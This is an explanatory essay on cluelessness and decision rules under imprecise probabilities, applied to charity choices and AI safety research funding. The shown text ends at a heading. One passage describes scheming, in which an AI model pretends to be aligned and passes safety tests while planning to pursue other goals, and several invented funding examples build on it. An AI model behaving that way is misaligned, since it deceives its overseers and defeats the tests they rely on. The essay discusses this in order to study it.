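# Robustly good actions under cluelessness, and their use in setting priorities for AI safety

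## Why it is hard to know which actions do good

Cluelessness is the condition of having no justified view about which of two actions has better consequences overall. The philosopher James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that consequences alone determine whether an action is right. Other moral theories face the problem too, since any plausible one gives consequences some weight. It is especially a problem for effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a fixed amount of money or time. Some of them now fund or carry out AI safety work, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. The most important effects of that work are years away and hard to measure. A common response is to look for "robustly good" actions, which means, very roughly, actions that are good across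 many of the ways the future might go.

### Bed nets or wishes

Suppose a donor has $3,000 to give to one of two charities. One hands out insecticide-treated bed nets in places with malaria. The other grants wishes to seriously ill children, such as a holiday or a day with a favourite footballer. Hilary Greaves, the Oxford philosopher whose work shaped much of the current debate, once used $3,000 as the cost of saving one child under five with nets, or about $50 for each year of healthy life. The figure is old, but the exact cost hardly matters here. Saving a child's life seems clearly better than giving a child a few very good days.

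But the nets also change how many people there will be. A child who survives may live another sixty years and have children too. But parents tend to have fewer children where fewer children die, so the population might end up larger or smaller than it would have been. It isn't obvious which would be better, since more people could mean faster economic growth, or more pressure on land and other resources. Citizens may also stop demanding front-line health care from their own governments if foreign donors pay for it, a worry that Greaves takes from Emily Clough.

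Greaves thinks the side effects are enormous, because humanity may have thousands of generations ahead of it, and sixty years of one person's life are unlikely to outweigh a change in population that continues through all of them. She says she has no idea whether the total is positive or negative. If it is negative, the nets could be worse than the wishes, and worse than keeping the money. Most of this problem does not apply to the wishes, mainly because they have so little effect.

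### Lenman's argument

Lenman's own example, which Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, involves a much smaller act than a health programme. Around 100 BC, in present-day southern Germany, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's victims are also, in a sense, victims of Richard's one kind act.

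The example is less unusual than it looks. Each person has two parents, four grandparents and so on, so Hitler's family tree has something like 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must each fill many places. Shiller points out that Hitler was a descendant of most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century.

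From there the argument against consequentialism goes roughly as it does in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009):

1. Actions that affect who comes into existence normally have massive effects that nobody can trace. So do actions that lead to such actions.
2. Many of the most serious things people do are of this kind, and so are a great many trivial ones.
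3. The effects anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the effects these actions really have.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, hardly anyone can tell whether such an act is right. This applies to Hitler's starting the Holocaust, which drastically changed who came to exist.
6. But everyone can tell that Hitler acted wrongly. So consequentialism is false.

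A stubborn consequentialist can accept widespread ignorance about right and wrong and deny that it counts against consequentialism. Joe Slater discusses this option in *The Journal of Ethics* (2026), but he does not expect many people to find it satisfying.

Shiller instead disputes the first step. He argues that if the world contains enough genuine chance, most effects of this sort fade. A card placed on top of a pack before a fair shuffle is no more likely than any other to be on top afterwards. The generations between Angie and Hitler may have worked like that shuffle. Sparing Angie made Hitler himself possible, but it may not have changed the odds of somebody just like him. The reply depends on chance being everywhere in nature, which remains an open question. It also applies only to effects that chance can scramble in this way. Giving out nets across a whole region is more like changing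 the number of cards in the pack, which shuffling does not undo.

### Simple cluelessness

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) accepts much of Lenman's argument before disagreeing with him. Greaves thinks the effects of an action do not die away over time, though G. E. Moore hoped in 1903 that they would. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm reaches the egg. Everything that child later does is then an effect of the good deed.

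Nor can one rely on the good and bad effects cancelling out. Toss a coin 10,000 times, stepping right for heads and left for tails, and on average you finish about 80 steps from where you began. After a million tosses it is about 800. The average distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so adding more and more random effects makes a large total more likely. Greaves concludes that, as far as actual consequences go, nobody should have a credence much above 0.5 that one act is better than another. (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.)

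Her way out is to judge acts by expected value instead: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let E₁ be a future with an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century and E₂ a future without one. Perhaps helping the old lady leads to E₁ and walking past leads to E₂. Perhaps it is the other way round. There is no more reason to believe one story than its mirror image, so each gets the same credence, p. Writing V for value, the dictator's contribution to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past is

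p × [V(E₁) − V(E₂)] + p × [V(E₂) − V(E₁)] = 0.

The same is true of every other effect of this kind, which leaves only the benefit of helping an old lady cross the road safely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Lenman anticipated this argument. It relies on a principle of indifference, by which people should give equal credence to possibilities when their evidence does not favour any of them, and that principle leads to contradictions. If you take a book from someone else's shelf without looking, indifference between red and not red gives a red cover a credence of one half, but indifference between red, blue, green, yellow and some other colour gives it one fifth. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Doctors rely on restricted versions whenever they interpret a medical trial, because the statistics start from a "flat" assumption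 about what the results might be. She admits that she cannot state the correct restriction, but this gap in the theory matters little here, because each dictator story matches its mirror image in every detail.

### Complex cluelessness

The stories about the bed nets do not match. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for choices between two acts where we have some reasons to think the first act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better than the second's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two against each other.

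The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated rest on different evidence about resources, growth or the value of extra lives. Because the two cases are not symmetric, a principle of indifference does not apply, and no sensible rule requires people to split their credence equally whenever a debate is unresolved. Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in this position should use a set of probability functions, since the evidence does not single one out.

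Greaves is also less sure than her followers sometimes are that the problem is a deep one. Choosing a job, a degree course or whether to have children has the same structure, with weighty reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people manage to make these choices, and someone who froze at every one would seem unwell. Greaves leaves open whether donors should be similarly untroubled, or whether the three conditions fail to capture what bothers them.

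Others doubt that the harmless cases exist. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails. In the earlier example, the old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her. Children who hear such stories may grow up more generous, and generous adults may give to bed-net charities, which raises all the hard questions about population again. No equally plausible chain of events follows if the stranger walks past.

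Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, finds a similar flaw in the definition. Helping the old lady raises the chance of becoming her friend, so the probabilities are not exactly equal. He repairs the definition by requiring only that there be no reason to expect *substantially* better unforeseeable effects from one act than from the other. He also explains why simple and complex cluelessness feel so different. The link from crossing the road to a particular child's birth is fragile, since almost any small change in the surroundings would break it, whereas the link from smoking to lung cancer would hold under many such changes. Complex cluelessness usually involves several robust links, some favoring one act and some the other.

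This helps only up to a point. Yim's chain of grandchildren is speculative, and its expected effect is presumably tiny, but so is the benefit of helping one person across a road. It seems safest to conclude that cluelessness comes in degrees and that very few actions are entirely free of the complex kind.

### Five responses, and an objection to the last

Greaves went through five ways of responding in a talk to effective altruist students in October 2020.

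1. Make the analysis more sophisticated. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, has done this. Its 2012 figures for the Against Malaria Foundation counted little besides the deaths of young children, while its 2020 figures also covered stillbirths, treatment costs and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Greaves applauds, but the sums still leave out population size in later generations.
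2. Give up on effective altruism. She finds this understandable and hopes it is wrong.
3. Make bolder estimates, with a best guess for everything down to the end of time. Her discomfort is that the guesses would be arbitrary. One donor could end up paying to increase the population while another paid to reduce it, and their money would cancel out.
4. Ignore whatever nobody can estimate. She thinks this tempting but mistaken. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, have since worked out formal versions of the idea.
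5. "Go longtermist": choose actions from the start for their effect on the very far future, such as lowering the risk of human extinction. This is the response she leans towards.

Her reason for the last suggestion is that bed net programmes have another purpose and affect the far future only by accident. She thinks somebody who aims at the far future directly might find actions that are easier to identify as good or bad, even though the far future is the source of the uncertainty.

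Friederich disagrees with Greaves on both points. He thinks the case for the nets is stronger than Greaves allows. Predictions that growing populations would exhaust the world's resources have a poor record. Since the best-known ones appeared, life expectancy has risen, child mortality has fallen, and the predicted collapse has not happened. Researchers can also investigate local side effects. GiveWell checked whether free nets ruin local net sellers or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and judged that neither was likely to outweigh the benefits. These are good answers about the coming decades, but they do not address Greaves's main worry, which is about the value of a larger or smaller population over thousands of generations.

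Friederich's objection to focusing on the long term is stronger. He accepts that the stakes may be high enough to justify a focus on the far future, but denies that this focus gets anyone out of complex cluelessness. Consider research on cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It could limit warming, but it could also add to warming by persuading governments that they need not cut emissions. With bed nets one can at least look at the charity's past record, whereas here even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions. Similarly, reducing nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more attractive. Greaves claimed only that some long-term projects would leave people *less* clueless, and Friederich does not show that none do. But a project's aim is weak evidence of whether it will do more good than harm, so anyone who recommends a long-term project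 as a way to reduce cluelessness has to make the case for that particular project.

In one of Friederich's examples, a group that cares about safety tries to build advanced AI before less careful rivals do. This could speed up development, so that the technology arrives before anyone knows how to keep it under control.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Researchers develop training methods, test how models behave, and study what goes on inside them. One danger they study is scheming, in which an AI model deliberately pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other goals later. A scheming model would do well on safety tests because it was being tested, so passing them would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

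### Four meanings of "robustly good"

In her talk, Greaves imagines working through a full analysis and deciding that nets are "robustly good" because they "robustly" increase the population, then realising that she could just as easily have made the opposite guess. That kind of robustness is not worth much. Other writers use the phrase for at least four different things, which the table uses invented numbers to distinguish. Suppose a larger population turns out to do either harm or good. The last two columns give expected values for a donor whose credence in harm is 0.2 or 0.6.

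| Donation | Value if growth does harm | Value if growth does good | Expected value, credence in harm 0.2 | Expected value, credence in harm 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to nets | −40 | +100 | 72 | 16 |
| Half to each | −19.5 | +50.5 | 36.5 | 8.5 |
| All to wishes | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

If "robustly good" means positive in every scenario, only the wishes qualify. This standard is very strict, and it gets stricter as people think of more scenarios. If we added a scenario in which one sick child's holiday leads to disaster, nothing in the table would qualify.

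A donor might instead require a result that is acceptable in every scenario. If the donor will tolerate a loss of at most 20, splitting the money passes this test and giving everything to nets fails. Much depends on how the donor sets the limit, because with a limit of 40 all three options pass and the test no longer helps the donor choose among them.

The nets are robustly good if the phrase means best under a range of probabilities. They have the highest expected value at every credence in harm from 0.2 to 0.6, even though they do serious damage in one of the two futures. This result depends on the range, because the wishes have higher expected value above about 0.71. Research on detecting scheming could also be robust in this sense. It might achieve almost nothing if models never scheme and still be the best choice for anyone whose credence in scheming is high enough.

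Finally, people call an action robustly good when many independent arguments support it, so that the case for it holds even if any one of them fails. The table cannot show this kind of robustness, which depends on the reasons behind the numbers. It is hard to make sure that the arguments are independent. For example, preventing child deaths and preventing stillbirths are both reasons to favour nets, but both depend on its being good that more children live. A donor who became convinced that a larger population does great harm would have to reconsider both.

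## Choosing when only a range of probabilities is justified

Greaves suggested that people who face complex cluelessness should use a set of probability functions. Each action then has one expected value per function, so the rule "choose the action with the highest expected value" no longer works. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several replacements, which give different answers even in very simple cases. Maximality, the rule that matters most in the debate about cluelessness, permits some choices that look plainly bad.

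### Representors

Bas van Fraassen calls such a set a representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have precise credences. If all the members think rain is more likely than snow, so does the person whose beliefs the set represents. If they disagree, the person has no view on which is more likely, which is different from thinking that rain and snow are equally likely.

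When new evidence comes in, a person updates each probability function in the set by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Suppose somebody's credences that AI models will scheme run from 0.1 to 0.6, and they learn something twice as likely if models scheme as if they do not. The odds of scheming double on every function, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, and odds of 3 to 2 become 3 to 1. The new range is about 0.18 to 0.75.

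A common argument for representors is that single numbers are falsely precise. For example, it is hard to justify a credence of 0.75 in four degrees of warming by 2080 over one of 0.7497. A difference that small rarely changes a decision, but *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives a better example. A pause in AI development might give safety researchers time to catch up. It might also come too early for them to learn much from it, or bind only careful developers while careless ones overtake them. DiGiovanni imagines someone who studies all this at length and still cannot say whether a pause would make a catastrophe more or less likely. The two sides don't seem equally strong to this person either. If pressed, they could name a number, but it would feel arbitrary.

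Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example gives a different kind of support. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but for a second draw they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Nobody who maximises expected value with one probability function can have both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. With a representor, red has probability 1/3 and black has a range from 0 to 2/3, so the preferences can be explained as avoiding bets with unknown odds. A less flattering explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, is that people suspect that anyone who offers them a bet has some advantage over them.

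Critics say that a best guess is always available. Commenting on Pablo's forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (2019), Halstead argued that even somebody with very wide ranges will have different average estimates for different problems, and can act on those. DiGiovanni replies that the average depends on what one chooses to average. The midpoint of a probability range from 0.1 to 0.6 is 0.35. Expressed as odds, the same range runs from 1/9 to 3/2, and its midpoint is about 0.81, which is a probability of about 0.45. Both methods look equally natural, and the difference can be large enough to change the decision.

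Critics also point out that forecasters who give precise probabilities for geopolitical events do better than chance, so their guesses must contain information. DiGiovanni accepts this for geopolitics but thinks it is little evidence about forecasts of the far future, which nobody has been able to check. A commenter on *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* would rather give one probability with a note on how easily it would change. That is sensible for someone who has a view, since the note describes how stable the view is, but the person in the example about the pause doesn't have one.

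The more awkward problem is how wide to make the set. DiGiovanni admits that a range with exact ends replaces one arbitrary number with two, and that the true boundaries are probably vague, but he thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. The range can't simply be made as wide as possible. If somebody's credences in scheming covered every value between 0 and 1, evidence that doubled the odds would leave the range unchanged, because each value in it would be the updated version of some other value in it. This person would never learn anything. Philosophers call this problem inertia. The BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* suggests that people may reasonably leave out some of the ambiguity to avoid it.

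### Four projects and the maximality rule

Suppose a funder can fund only one of four projects. Projects A and B are specialist bets. Project A develops ways to detect scheming, which is useless if models never scheme. Project B trains models to report their own mistakes, which works only if they are not scheming. Project C is a generalist bet that improves the security around AI systems and helps moderately whether or not models scheme. Project D hands much of safety research over to AI models, which would be excellent if they are trustworthy and disastrous if they scheme. The payoffs below are invented, and p is the probability that models scheme.

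| Option | Payoff if models scheme | Payoff if they do not | Expected value | Range for p from 0.1 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | 1 to 6 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 − 6p | 2.4 to 5.4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −10 | 9 | 9 − 19p | −2.4 to 7.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A funder with a single credence p can simply choose the option with the highest expected value. That is D when p is below 3/13 (about 0.23), B from there up to 0.375, and A above that. C is never best. It comes closest at p = 0.375, where its expected value is 3 and that of both A and B is 3.75.

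Now suppose the evidence justifies only the range from 0.1 to 0.6. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless a single alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor. This rules out only the option of doing nothing, since A, B and C are each worth more than zero across the whole range. D is permissible because it has the highest expected value when p is close to 0.1, even though its expected value is negative when p is above 9/19, or about 0.47.

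Maximality permits C, even though some other project has higher expected value whatever the probability is. A beats C whenever p is above 0.3, and B beats C whenever p is below 0.5. Maximality excludes an option only if a single rival beats it at every probability in the range, and neither A nor B does.

Under a stricter rule, which Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, calls the liberal rule, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function. This rule permits A, B and D but excludes C. Mogensen objects that it rules out the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, since no single function supports both bets. He also objects that it cannot be built up from comparisons between pairs of options. If only A and C are available, or only B and C, the liberal rule permits C. When all three are available, C becomes impermissible, although neither A nor B is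 better than C in a pairwise comparison. Whether that is a fault is debatable, since one could equally say that C was acceptable in each pair only because no better project was available on some of the functions.

Maximality has its own problems, such as permitting people to pass up a sure gain. In a case that Mogensen takes from Adam Elga, someone hears in advance that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. One bet wins $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The other wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. Suppose the person's credences in the claim run from 0.1 to 0.8. Each bet taken alone then has a positive expected value at some of these credences and a negative one at others, so maximality permits the person to refuse each in turn and forgo the sure $5.

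A defender can apply the rule to whole plans. The plan of accepting both bets is worth $5 on every probability function and the plan of refusing both is worth nothing, so refusing both is impermissible. A series of choices can then be irrational even though each choice in it is fine on its own. That drawback seems tolerable, and people probably live with it already. For example, someone can reasonably put off a dentist's appointment by a day on any given day, but not every day for ten years.

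### Bed nets and wishes under maximality

Mogensen claims only that maximality is too plausible to dismiss, not that it is correct. He says people should therefore avoid conclusions that conflict with it, such as the conclusion that donors who want to do the most good should prefer funding bed nets to granting wishes.

Mogensen's example is the wish of Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia and spent a day in 2013 as Batman's sidekick while thousands of people lined the streets of San Francisco. The event cost the city about $105,000. The philosopher Peter Singer doubted that spending so much was wise, because saving a life is better than granting a wish. Mogensen answers that this is true only if everything else is equal.

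Like Greaves, Mogensen thinks that long-run effects determine how the options compare, whichever reasonable probability function one uses. His main example is the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that, if the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, reducing this risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. So even a tiny effect of the nets on extinction risk could matter far more than the children they save.

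But nobody knows whether the nets raise that risk or lower it. Studies reach different conclusions even about whether births fall enough to offset the deaths avoided, and their methods have different weaknesses. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable representor will contain at least one probability function on which the wishes have higher expected value. If it also contains one that favors the nets, neither charity is better than the other under maximality, and both are permissible.

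He cannot prove that a representor has to be this wide, because nobody has a workable theory of which probability functions a body of evidence allows. He acknowledges that he is relying on intuition here. He also says he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he cannot find a decision theory that supports them, gives weight to long-run effects, and accounts for how little anyone knows about those effects.

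Halstead thought this argument would prove too much, because walking blindly into a road also has endless unpredictable effects, yet nobody seriously thinks it might be just as good for them as using the pavement. Max Daniel answered, in the same discussion under Pablo's post, that people are much less ignorant about their own lives than about the good of the whole world. A life lasts decades, and somebody who dislikes a new job can leave it, but if the child you saved from drowning grows up to be a dictator, there is not much you can do. Daniel seems to be right, because it is hard to think of a reasonable probability function on which stepping into traffic is good for you, but easy to find one on which the nets do more harm than good.

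Halstead also asked why ignorance about one charity should carry over to others. Daniel answered that many actions slightly affect the pace of technological growth, which affects the risk of extinction in ways that nobody can predict. This is a reason to expect similar ignorance about many actions, though it still has to be shown case by case. Mogensen expects the problem to affect even projects that aim at the far future, because the people who run them will never see whether they worked.

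Adding more charities to the comparison might rule out the wishes under the liberal rule. Suppose that on some function the nets are worse than the wishes because a growing population does great harm. On that function, family planning is presumably better than either. If every function has some alternative that beats the wishes, then the wishes, like project C, are never best and so are impermissible under the liberal rule. Maximality would still permit them unless a single alternative beat them on every function. Mogensen is not sure that the alternatives exist, since many programmes that looked sensible have had no effect or made things worse.

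### Why a small bonus does not help

When two options are exactly equal, any small improvement to one settles the choice. For example, a one-cent discount on one of two identical jars of jam is a reason to take that jar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a small improvement need not settle the choice between options that a person cannot compare.

A's expected value minus B's is 16p − 6, which runs from −4.4 when p is 0.1 to +3.6 when p is 0.6. If project A finds a cheaper office, worth an extra 1 in both scenarios, the difference runs from −3.4 to +4.6. A is still better on some probability functions and worse on others, so maximality still permits both projects. A would need a bonus of more than 4.4 to be better than B on every function.

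The nets would need a vastly larger bonus than that, because the gap comes from effects on the whole future. Even if they saved a thousand more children, the range of their long-run effects would extend from far below zero to far above it.

DiGiovanni makes the same point about evidence. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. If the number rose to 40,000, the case for a pause would be slightly stronger, and every function in the representor should shift a little. But someone who had no idea whether a pause would help will normally still have no idea after the extra signatures. The same is true of much research. A funder who studies only the questions that are easy to answer may learn a lot and still be unable to say whether the project does more good than harm.

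People can still act when maximality permits both options. DiGiovanni thinks they should then choose on other moral grounds, such as a duty to address atrocities that are happening now. Somebody could also fund A because they promised to, without claiming to know that A has better consequences.

### Cautious rules

A funder who wants more guidance could use one of three common rules that focus on what might go wrong. The first picks the option whose worst payoff in any scenario is highest. The second, Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value on any probability function in the representor is highest. The third, minimax regret, picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its payoff and that of the best option there.

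The best project is A if models scheme, with a value of 10, and D if they do not, with a value of 9. So C has a regret of 7 in the first case and 6 in the second, and its greatest regret is 7.

| Option | Worst payoff | Lowest expected value | Greatest regret | Greatest regret if D is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 2.4 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| D | −10 | −2.4 | 20 | not available |
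| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All three rules favour C, the only project that would not be chosen under any single probability. Robust satisficing, which requires an acceptable result in every scenario, also favours C if the funder sets the minimum acceptable payoff at 2.

Judging each option by its lowest expected value amounts to acting as if the probability function that is worst for that option were true. Mogensen thinks a rational person may be that pessimistic but surely does not have to be. The rule can also require people to pay to avoid free information. Someone who follows it may prefer one option whichever way an experiment comes out, yet not prefer it before the experiment. The rule does handle Elga's bets well, because someone who thinks ahead will take the first bet, knowing that they will then want to take the second and be sure of the $5.

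Minimax regret is less pessimistic, because it counts missed opportunities as well as losses. DiGiovanni lists it among the ideas worth exploring if maximality gives too little guidance. The final column of the table shows its flaw. Suppose the team behind D finds another funder and withdraws. If there is no scheming, the best payoff is now B's 6 instead of D's 9, so A's greatest regret falls from 9 to 6, while C's stays at 7. Under minimax regret, the funder should therefore switch from C to A because D withdrew, even though the rule would never have chosen D, whose greatest regret was 20.

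One can defend this by saying that how bad a mistake is depends on what else was possible. That is reasonable when somebody has to answer for a decision afterwards. It is much harder to accept as advice about how to do the most good, since A and C would do as much good after the withdrawal as before it. In practice, the answer also depends on which proposals the funder happened to list.

### Rolling a die between A and B

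In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, published the entries to an essay competition about cluelessness. The competition targeted DiGiovanni's argument that concern for everyone's good never justifies preferring one action to another. In the winning entry, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) tries to show that such preferences are sometimes justified even if maximality is right.

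Suppose a person knows so little about a claim that their representor contains probabilities for it below 0.01 and above 0.99. They can choose an option that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, one that saves 100 lives if it is false, or one that saves one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than the sure thing on every probability function in the representor, so maximality permits saving just one life. Thornley thinks this is plainly wrong, because on every function at least one gamble is far better than the sure thing.

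He then adds a fair coin, so that the person can take one gamble on heads and the other on tails. Whatever the probability p of the claim, this saves 50 lives in expectation, since 0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50. Under every probability function, the coin toss is better than saving one life for certain, so once the toss is an option, choosing the certain life is impermissible under maximality itself.

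Project C has the same weakness. The funder could roll an eight-sided die and fund A on a 1, 2 or 3 and B on anything else. If models scheme, this is worth 3/8 × 10 = 3.75 in expectation. If they do not, it is worth 5/8 × 6 = 3.75. C is worth 3 in both scenarios, so rolling the die is worth 0.75 more whatever p is. It also has a higher worst-case expected value than C, and its greatest regret, calculated from the expected payoff in each scenario, is 6.25, compared with 7 for C. The two rules that seemed to favour C most strongly did so only because the mixture was not among the options.

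If the grant can be divided, the funder can split it instead of rolling the die. Giving three eighths of the money to A and five eighths to B produces 3.75 in either scenario, provided that results are proportional to money. Research projects often need a minimum amount to start, in which case splitting may be worse than rolling.

This works generally, by a 1984 result of Pearce's that Thornley cites. If an option is not even joint best on any function in the representor, then some mixture of other options beats it on every function. (The result assumes a finite list of options and a representor that includes every weighted average of its members.) Thornley concludes that clueless people should not choose such an option, but may choose any option that is the single best on at least one function. An easy way to find one of these is to maximise expected value using the probability they would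 give if forced to name one, which Thornley says is almost back where the debate began.

Options that are never best are harder to find in real life than in the table. Thornley suggested giving $5 to a wish charity as an example. He argued that nobody could decide, just by thinking, that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so it can never be the best amount. A commenter pointed out that this does not follow, because the three amounts might be equally good. In the table, for example, a new project worth exactly 3.75 in both scenarios would tie with A and B at a probability of 0.375 and lose to one of them at every other probability. It would never be the single best option, yet no mixture beats it. Thornley agreed that his test fails. The remaining test is to ask directly whether careful thought could lead someone to rank an action first or joint first, which he admits is much harder to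 answer.

The competition's judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, one of the philosophers who wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that the winning essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. Clifton called Thornley's argument "really neat" but thought that being best on one function is very weak support for an action. An action can be best on one function and terrible on another. Continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company might be like that, if leaving to campaign for a pause is better on some other function. In the example, D is the single best project whenever p is below 3/13, so Thornley's advice permits it, although it is the only project that can do harm. Clifton would not let such support override common-sense morality or other ethical views.

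Clifton also doubts that people should prefer the die to C. Suppose the funder rolls a 2, so the grant goes to A. The choice is then between A and C, and neither is better on every function. The funder preferred rolling to C but knew in advance that this preference would disappear once the die stopped, whichever number came up. Thornley replies, in the comments under his essay, that randomising can be worth something in itself. If only one of two people can have a benefit, a coin toss may be fairer than simply picking one. This has little to do with why the die beats C, even if it is true. He argues more convincingly that anyone who rejects the preference must also reject a very plausible principle, such as that one should prefer an option that is better on every function.

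Thornley himself points out an even odder consequence of his view. A mixture can beat C even if it includes some chance of an option that is definitely worse than C. For example, rolling a die that gives an 85% chance of the mixture of A and B and a 15% chance of doing nothing is worth about 3.19, which is still more than C's value of 3.

Clifton's worry does not apply to a funder who can divide the money, because that funder does not need to roll a die. The case against C is therefore fairly secure where results are proportional to money, but it does not show how to choose among A, B and D.

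### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which shared second place, argues against maximality itself. In its thought experiment, a group of beings face lifelong torture. Someone can either do nothing or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing because the range includes the added nanosecond.

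B and C are a less dramatic example of the same thing. When p is 0.1, B is better than C by 2.4. C is better only when p is above 0.5, and by 0.6 at most, but that is enough for maximality to permit both. If the top of the funder's range were 0.49 instead of 0.6, B would be better on every function and maximality would forbid C. Vinding objects that a tiny change in evidence can create a definite preference where there was none, while much larger changes elsewhere make no difference. This objection is more serious because even defenders of representors admit that the ends of the range are vague.

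He proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. Where one option has higher expected value on every function, the degree is 1. Otherwise he suggests, as an illustration and not as the final answer, this formula:

degree to which X is better than Y = (midpoint of X − midpoint of Y) ÷ (half-width of X + half-width of Y)

Each midpoint and half-width describes a project's range of expected value. B's range is 2.4 to 5.4, with a midpoint of 3.9 and a half-width of 1.5. C is always worth 3, so its half-width is zero. B is therefore better than C to degree 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. A has a midpoint of 3.5 and a half-width of 2.5, so B is better than A only to degree 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1. D has the lowest midpoint of the four projects, 2.35.

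Small bonuses now count for something. If a charity does a definite amount of good d, and its other effects range evenly from −h to h, the degree to which it is better than doing nothing is d/h. For bed nets, d/h might be 1/1,000 or much less. A donor could act on such a small number, but it is unclear how much confidence they should have in it.

According to Aldred and Tremlett, Mogensen took the objections to maximality seriously but was unsure what a degree of preference is. Maximality concerns whether one option is at least as good as another, which seems to be a yes-or-no question. A related puzzle is what a representor stands for. Elliott's *How to Read a Representor* describes a popular interpretation on which the set represents only the comparisons of likelihood that all its functions share. On this interpretation, there is no reason to care how far a function lies from the others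 or how large a majority agrees. Vinding replies that some functions are surely more plausible than others, and that it would be surprising if plausibility stopped at a sharp line.

Clifton's more technical objection was that the formula can reverse its ranking of two options when the same thing is added to both. In Vinding's example, the four most extreme functions in a representor give X expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1, and give Y expected values of 0, 0, 0 and −2. X ranges from −1 to 1 and Y from −2 to 0, so X is better to degree 0.5. Now add a background event that the choice does not affect, with expected values of −1, −1, 1 and 1. X's total ranges from −2 to 0 and Y's from −1 to 1, so Y is better to degree 0.5. Vinding thinks this may be defensible if what matters is the range of total outcomes. It is hard to agree, because a war on another continent that neither of two grants could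 affect should not determine which grant to make.

This reversal cannot happen with A, B, C and D, because there are only two scenarios. The midpoint of each project's range is then its expected value when p is 0.35, the middle of the funder's credences. So the formula ranks the projects as a person with a credence of 0.35 would. The old complaint about averages applies here too, since someone who averaged the odds instead would get 0.45 and choose A over B.

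Clifton's main doubt was that real ranges are so fuzzy that nobody could say which midpoint is higher. The example suggests that this depends on the margin. If the top of the funder's range is 0.7 instead of 0.6, A overtakes B, so the earlier degree of 0.1 gave little reason to prefer B. B is still better than C, though only to degree 0.33, and stays ahead of C until the top of the range reaches 0.9. A funder who is roughly sure of the range can therefore learn something from the formula that they could not learn from maximality.

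DiGiovanni doubts that anybody is even roughly sure when the far future is at stake. In the comments under Vinding's essay, he says that when he considers all the consequences of an action, including those nobody has thought of, he sees no reason to expect the upper end of the range to be further from zero than the lower end. Vinding answers that for some strategies, such as research that improves these estimates, the arguments in favour are better than those against.

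## The argument that no action can be shown to be better

DiGiovanni's answer to Vinding comes from a much larger argument, the one the competition targeted, which he published in 2025 as a series of four essays. Its conclusion applies to choosing between two charities and to choosing between AI safety work and something else.

The argument begins with unawareness, which means failing to conceive of some relevant possibilities, or conceiving of them only roughly. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty. People who bet on a horse race don't know which horse will win, but they have a list of the runners. Somebody who wants to improve the whole future hasn't thought of many of the possible outcomes, and can describe some of the others only vaguely.

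### Three premises

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, restates the argument with three premises, which go roughly like this:

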